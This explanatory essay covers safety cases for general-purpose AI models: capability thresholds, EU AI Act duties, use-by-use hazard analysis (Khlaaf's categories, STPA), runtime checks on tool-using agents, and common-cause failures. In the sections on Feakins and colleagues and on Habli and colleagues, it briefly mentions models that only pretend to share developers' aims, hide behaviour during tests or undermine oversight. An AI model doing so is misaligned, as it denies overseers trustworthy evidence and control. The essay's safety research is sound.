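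In June 2026 Anthropic had called its CB-2 judgement on an earlier model, Mythos 5, "much less clear" than for previous models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The outside assessment *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the later verdict depends mostly on exercises with human testers. Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision but asks what result would have led to a different one. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how close a model is to the threshold, and the verdict gives little support to a figure like 10⁻⁷.

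Anthropic doesn't rely only on that verdict. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company applied protections for both thresholds to Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only one.

The thresholds also include some context of use. CB-1 specifies a purpose (making a weapon) and a kind of user. Anthropic's threat model for AI systems that might act against their developers' intentions covers only systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and both conditions are facts about deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treats the company's own use of its models separately from outside use. So assessors who start from catastrophic harms still describe a coarse context of use, as ordinary hazard analysts sometimes do.

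### One model under two names

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations working on beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

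An assessor can't determine which product is safe to offer to whom from a test of the underlying model's abilities. A safety case for Fable would depend heavily on its filters, while one for Mythos would depend more on how well Anthropic vets applicants, so neither could simply replace the other. Anthropic treated safeguards as essential when it launched the first Fable model in June. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that, without them, the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage".

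Safeguards can also change while a product keeps its name. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping harmless requests. It still barred work that could be used for good or harm in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but a safety case written in June would have needed an update in August even if nobody had altered the model.

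Buhl and colleagues can account for all this because their scope includes safeguards and access. Their conclusion would then apply to a product offered to certain people on certain terms. Only an inability argument supports a safety claim about the model regardless of who uses it and how, and each such argument covers only one harm.

### Tests at the end, or care throughout

Some safety engineers sympathetic to safety cases think AI researchers have borrowed too little of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly justify a release by testing the finished model. In effect, the developer calls the system safe because nobody found a serious problem at the end of development.

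Aerospace engineers test engines against hazards such as bird strikes, but Feakins and colleagues describe such tests as one step among many. The case for an aircraft's safety also rests on decisions engineers make throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. For an AI model, comparable decisions include changing the training to limit dangerous knowledge and considering the risks of a new design before building it. The engineers would keep updating the case until the system goes out of service.

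Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues both point to the use of safety cases in other industries. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this record is no reason to trust an AI developer's safety case if the developer leaves out the methods those industries use. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about AI developers' use of safety terms.

The criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions, than to Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to start the safety case during development and revise it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss this, but consider the discussion brief. Their criticism of the sketch has some merit, because the sketch's evidence consists mainly of expert opinion, forecasts and tests of what the model can do.

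They also ask when a fault becomes a hazard if only catastrophes count. A model trained towards the wrong goal might cause a small loss in one setting and an enormous one in another. It would be odd to call that goal a hazard only once the expected damage reached billions of dollars.

Yet Feakins and colleagues keep much of the approach. They think its tests could form an important part of safety evaluation, and they accept qualitative arguments. The top claim in their worked example is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They place two hazardous events beneath this claim: the model helps someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, or it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

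Their example doesn't specify an application either. They call for context-specific risk assessment, but evidently think engineers can begin work on a general-purpose model by naming a catastrophic event. That counts against a literal reading of Dobbe's statement that nobody can make any claims about safety without a context.

### Purpose and capability in the EU AI Act

European law uses both approaches. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

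For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act relies on an "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". Much as in ordinary hazard analysis, the provider must look for risks that arise in that use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The Act places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure for the imaginary model in the safety-case sketch. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, whatever its customers use the model for.

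A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show they comply. It names four risks providers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code starts from a short list of severe harms, much as Buhl and colleagues do.

Anthropic follows the Code through its own compliance framework. Its manipulation results show how uncertain a proxy test can be. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of the company's manipulation thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to distinguish strong models from one another.

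The rules based on capability are further along than those based on purpose. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). In June 2026 the EU's legislators approved changes to the Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026; EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes postponed the deadline for most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses to December 2, 2027. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU mainly gained time.

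For now, the EU can enforce its rules on model capabilities, but most of its rules on particular high-risk uses have not yet taken effect. Mills notes that under those later rules, a company that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider. An employer that turned a general chatbot into a hiring tool would have to state the tool's purpose and analyse the risks of using it that way.

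## The reply that context can be supplied, one use at a time

Khlaaf recommends supplying the missing context by writing an operational design domain (ODD) for each intended use of a general-purpose model and analysing that use separately. An employer that states the purpose of its hiring tool has already taken the first step. A hospital that wants help with clinical notes would analyse note-writing, and it would need a new analysis before letting the same model answer patients' questions.

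### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf's assessors choose an application and a level of detail, such as the product's specification, its code or its daily operation. They then go through five categories, which take the place of the roads and weather in a car's ODD:

| Category | What it covers | Main options |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | 17 |
| Users | People who use the system, check its output or appear in its data | 8 |
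| Vector | The part of the system where the harm starts, such as the data, the model or the interface | 6 |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as race, age, disability and language | 19 |
| Assets | Things the organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power | 7 |

Assessors have to consider every category, including those where they don't expect a risk. When a combination suggests a hazard, they write an entry giving its source, the event that would trigger it and the likely effects. They rate its severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The grid comes from the Department of Defense standard, but the severity levels also cover discrimination, manipulation and radicalisation. The assessors then choose safeguards and rate the hazard again.

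The "users" category is unusually detailed about the "human in the loop", the person a company assigns to oversee an AI system. Khlaaf complains that companies often don't explain what this person is supposed to do, and lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, being accountable for them, and simply being a "warm body". A nurse who has time to check every note can prevent harm that a nurse who only signs off the notes probably can't.

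### The skin-cancer entry

Khlaaf's most complete example is a hazard in software that classifies images of skin for signs of cancer. The training data don't properly represent some groups of people, so when someone uses the software on skin that isn't white, it may miss a cancer or call it benign. The entry lists the application as human health, the user as the end user, the vector as training data, the protected characteristic as race and the asset as data. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B (critical and probable), which is a high risk on the Department of Defense's grid.

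The spaces for safeguards and the second rating are blank. A developer might fill them in by adding images of darker skin, retraining the software and measuring how many cancers it still misses. If misses became rare enough to count as "remote", the rating would fall to 2D, a medium risk. The severity would stay the same, because each missed cancer would be just as dangerous.

The original rating is debatable. Skin cancer can kill, and Khlaaf's scale puts death in category 1. The B in the rating also isn't based on data.

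A more serious limitation is that this software is a classifier with only one job, so most of its context was clear before anyone started filling in the table. Khlaaf's other two entries concern a self-driving car's planning software and the workers who label toxic training data. None of the three shows an assessor starting with a general-purpose chatbot and arriving at a list of hazards for one use.

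The year before, Khlaaf and four co-authors had examined a more general kind of model, one that writes computer code, in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). The paper adapted the Department of Defense standard by defining new severity levels, harms and losses. Khlaaf reused these in 2023 but found it unclear how assessors could apply the framework across many applications. Its suggested sources of hazards, such as "application" and "system design", were too general to help anyone identify a particular hazard. The five categories are Khlaaf's attempt to fix that.

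### How much work one use takes

A rough calculation shows the size of the task. Choosing one main option from each category gives

17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528 combinations.

Fixing the application leaves 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations. At ten minutes each, one person working 40 hours a week would need about six months for a single application and almost nine years for the full set.

These figures are only a guide. Assessors could quickly dismiss many combinations, and others would lead to the same hazard. But "human health" covers both a skin classifier and a chatbot that talks to grieving people, so one application may need several analyses. Naming the precise use helps more than the figures suggest, because assessors can then see which combinations to skip.

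*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) applies an automated version of STPA, the method that looks for hazards in interactions, to an assistant for electronic medical records. The analysis produced 5,138 candidate safety requirements for this one use. Many overlapped, and a language model merged a sample of 205 into 77. Merging the full list would therefore make it much shorter, but somebody with medical knowledge would still have to decide which requirements mattered, and no such expert took part.

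### Tracing who controls what

With Khlaaf's table, assessors look in many places, but Khlaaf accepts that they also need methods such as STPA. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems. One warns doctors in the Netherlands that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another, under development in Canada, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third is a type of image generator that artists use to sketch scenes for videos.

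For each system, they drew three diagrams showing who or what controls each step. The sepsis diagrams raised the question of whether doctors may ignore an alarm. If they may, the doctors control how the software affects treatment. If the hospital requires them to act on the alarm, the software partly controls the doctors, and a false alarm becomes more dangerous. The model and its accuracy are the same in both cases, so testing the model wouldn't reveal the difference.

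The image generator is the best test of Khlaaf's remedy because it can produce almost any image. Rismani and colleagues chose one use, storyboarding, then interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 developers and artists. They could then list possible losses, such as less diverse images or damage to an artist's reputation, and trace them to actions such as a developer setting a safety filter badly.

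This is good evidence that analysts can apply an established method to a general-purpose model once they have specified a use. It is much weaker evidence that doing so prevents harm, because the researchers didn't compare STPA with another method or check whether the hazards they found later caused harm. They also warn that the method takes time and expertise, and that a poor analysis could give false assurance.

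### Joining the model's safety case to the system's

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a structure for connecting evidence about a model to a safety case for one use. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The structure has three layers of argument. The top layer is the argument that using the system is ethically acceptable, the middle layer that the whole system is safe where people use it, and the bottom layer that the model is good enough for its part in the system. The middle layer has to cover what happens both inside and outside the defined context.

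One of their examples shows why an official description of use may not be enough. Under the written procedure in intensive care, nurses should have a prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a nurse may give the drug when a doctor says to, and the doctor writes the prescription later. An AI tool that required the prescription first would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

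In another example, engineers who knew the use reduced a hazard in a model for treating sepsis. The model recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Such changes can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. The engineers changed the model's inputs and penalised large jumps during training, which cut the figure to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. Nobody would have looked for the problem without knowing what the model was for.

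That sepsis model had a single purpose. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues offer a template adapted from Clymer and colleagues, along with test results for an older Claude model. They don't follow a general-purpose model from its developer's tests to a finished safety case for one deployment, and they call for case studies on actual systems.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What’s Your Context*, build on this structure for engineers who put closed-source models into safety-critical products, such as clinical assistants. They warn that the development of such models can be too complex for methods designed for a specific context.

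### Limiting what an AI agent may do

Engineers can reduce their dependence on a model by putting a simpler check around it. Habli and colleagues describe a monitor that limits the commands an AI component sends to a drone's propellers, so the drone can't suddenly swerve. This works well when the safe limit is easy to state, but it is harder with image recognition software, because the monitor has no correct answer to compare with the software's output.

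Hong and colleagues tested similar checks on AI agents that use software tools to carry out tasks. For example, a program can refuse to cancel a flight that has already departed, whatever the agent or customer wants. Across three specialised assistants, such checks could enforce 74% of the safety and security rules, and nearly all of these needed only simple code. The results below are for agents running on GPT-5, which had all the rules in its instructions:

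| Assistant | Rules a program could enforce | Tasks that broke such a rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car voice control | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks brought these violations to zero because they block any action that breaks a rule. Newer models would probably break fewer rules unaided, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. However, it covers only the rules someone has written, and the remaining 26% include important ones, such as not making up information. So the checks depend on a good hazard analysis.

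In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe the whole context of use in an "operational envelope", which specifies an agent's permitted actions, its subject area, the conditions that must always hold, the applicable regulations and how independently the agent may act. An agent that looks for money laundering might be allowed to report suspicious activity but not to approve loans, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them.

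The paper opens with a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule had removed the accents from Vietnamese names. An analyst who knew only that the agent "checks names" could easily have overlooked this problem.

Tuan and Sanyal then used descriptions of four regulated industries to generate test scenarios automatically. The scenarios covered 48.3% of the legal requirements on a checklist, below the 95% minimum they propose. A prompt giving only the agent's role and industry covered about 41%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Each set had only 30 scenarios for 25 requirements, so larger sets might do better. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. Even so, the result suggests that describing the context is easier than testing everything in it.

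### What a model's supplier could promise

Car-part suppliers often don't know which vehicle their product will go into. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, lets them develop a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down how it assumes carmakers will use the part and the safety requirements that follow, then designs the part to meet them. The carmaker checks those assumptions against the real vehicle. If one is false, somebody must change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

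*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the broader practice of using safety cases for components within the application's safety case as typical of safety engineering.

A model developer could copy half of this arrangement fairly easily. It might state that it assumes doctors write their notes in English, a doctor reads every summary before saving it, and the model can't order drugs. A hospital could check each assumption. The harder half is promising how well the model will perform if the assumptions hold. A chip maker can say how reliably its chip detects certain faults, but no model developer can yet say how often a summary will leave out an allergy. The stated assumptions would still be useful, because the hospital could see from them which uses the developer had never considered.

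The hospital also can't inspect the training data of a closed model, and the developer doesn't know the ward's routines. Because of this kind of gap in knowledge, Hong and colleagues left out ten enforceable rules for the medical assistant. They had no expert to supply details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

Putting all the legal duties on the hospital's side might not make the finished product safer. A co-author of a study of this problem warns in Fast Company Middle East that when rules apply only to the company building the application, the model's developer may do less. This conclusion comes from a game-theoretic model, so it shows a possible effect rather than a measured one.

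Updates add to the problem. Under Tuan and Sanyal's scheme, a safety certificate becomes invalid whenever the agent's code or underlying model changes, so a hospital that rents a model over the internet would have to repeat its tests each time the developer replaced the model.

### Open-ended products and users who wander

The use-by-use approach fits a booking assistant much better than a general assistant sold for whatever the customer wants. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for AI agents. None of the 55 sets for general-purpose agents included checkable rules that applied across the agent's tasks, compared with five of the 25 for specialised agents. A narrow purpose makes such rules easier to write, but most of the specialised sets still lacked them.

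A company could analyse its general assistant's most common uses, but customers would still find others. Even a specialised product has this problem. A doctor using a note-writing assistant may ask it to suggest a dose because the text box is there. Like a driverless car that has left its domain, the assistant would have to detect that the request is outside its intended use and respond safely, in this case by declining to answer.

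Restricting an agent's tools prevents some of these excursions. An agent that can reach only an airline's booking system can't alter a medical record, whatever the user types. But it can still give bad medical advice in the chat unless the developer also restricts what it may write.

### One flaw in many deployments

A separate analysis for each use can also miss a danger that the uses share. Suppose 100 hospitals use assistants built on the same model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, on average one hospital has a failure each year, and its neighbours can help. If the failures all come from one flaw in the model, all 100 hospitals fail together about once a century. Each hospital's analysis gives the same 1% in both cases.

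ALLAI's *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024) warns that general-purpose models can become "singular points of failure" for countless applications. Safety engineers have long studied such common causes of failure, and McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, ask whether the same ideas could help judge how strong AI safeguards are. For instance, two filters built on the same model might let the same attack through.

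Someone therefore has to examine the shared model as well as each use. Habli and colleagues make the developer responsible for showing that a model doesn't hide its behaviour during tests or undermine human oversight, since either would be worrying in any application. They would assess the safety risk once the context is known. Under this division, the capability tests that Buhl and colleagues rely on become one part of a safety case for a particular use.

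### Using a simpler model

Dobbe's other option, building a simpler model for safety-critical work, avoids several of these problems. The sepsis warning system that Rismani and colleagues studied uses linear regression, a basic statistical method, to estimate one probability, so it can't be used for other tasks such as writing a discharge letter. Its developers know which patients it is for, and a flaw in it won't affect banks and airlines.

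A simpler model still needs a hazard analysis. The skin classifier does only one task, but it could still miss cancers in groups of patients missing from its training data. Simpler models also can't do everything a hospital may need. A regression model cannot summarise a conversation between a doctor and a patient, so a hospital that needs summaries has to choose between using a general-purpose model with strict limits and having staff keep writing the notes. But for a hospital that needs only a sepsis warning, a general-purpose model would add hazards to analyse and no extra function the hospital had asked for.
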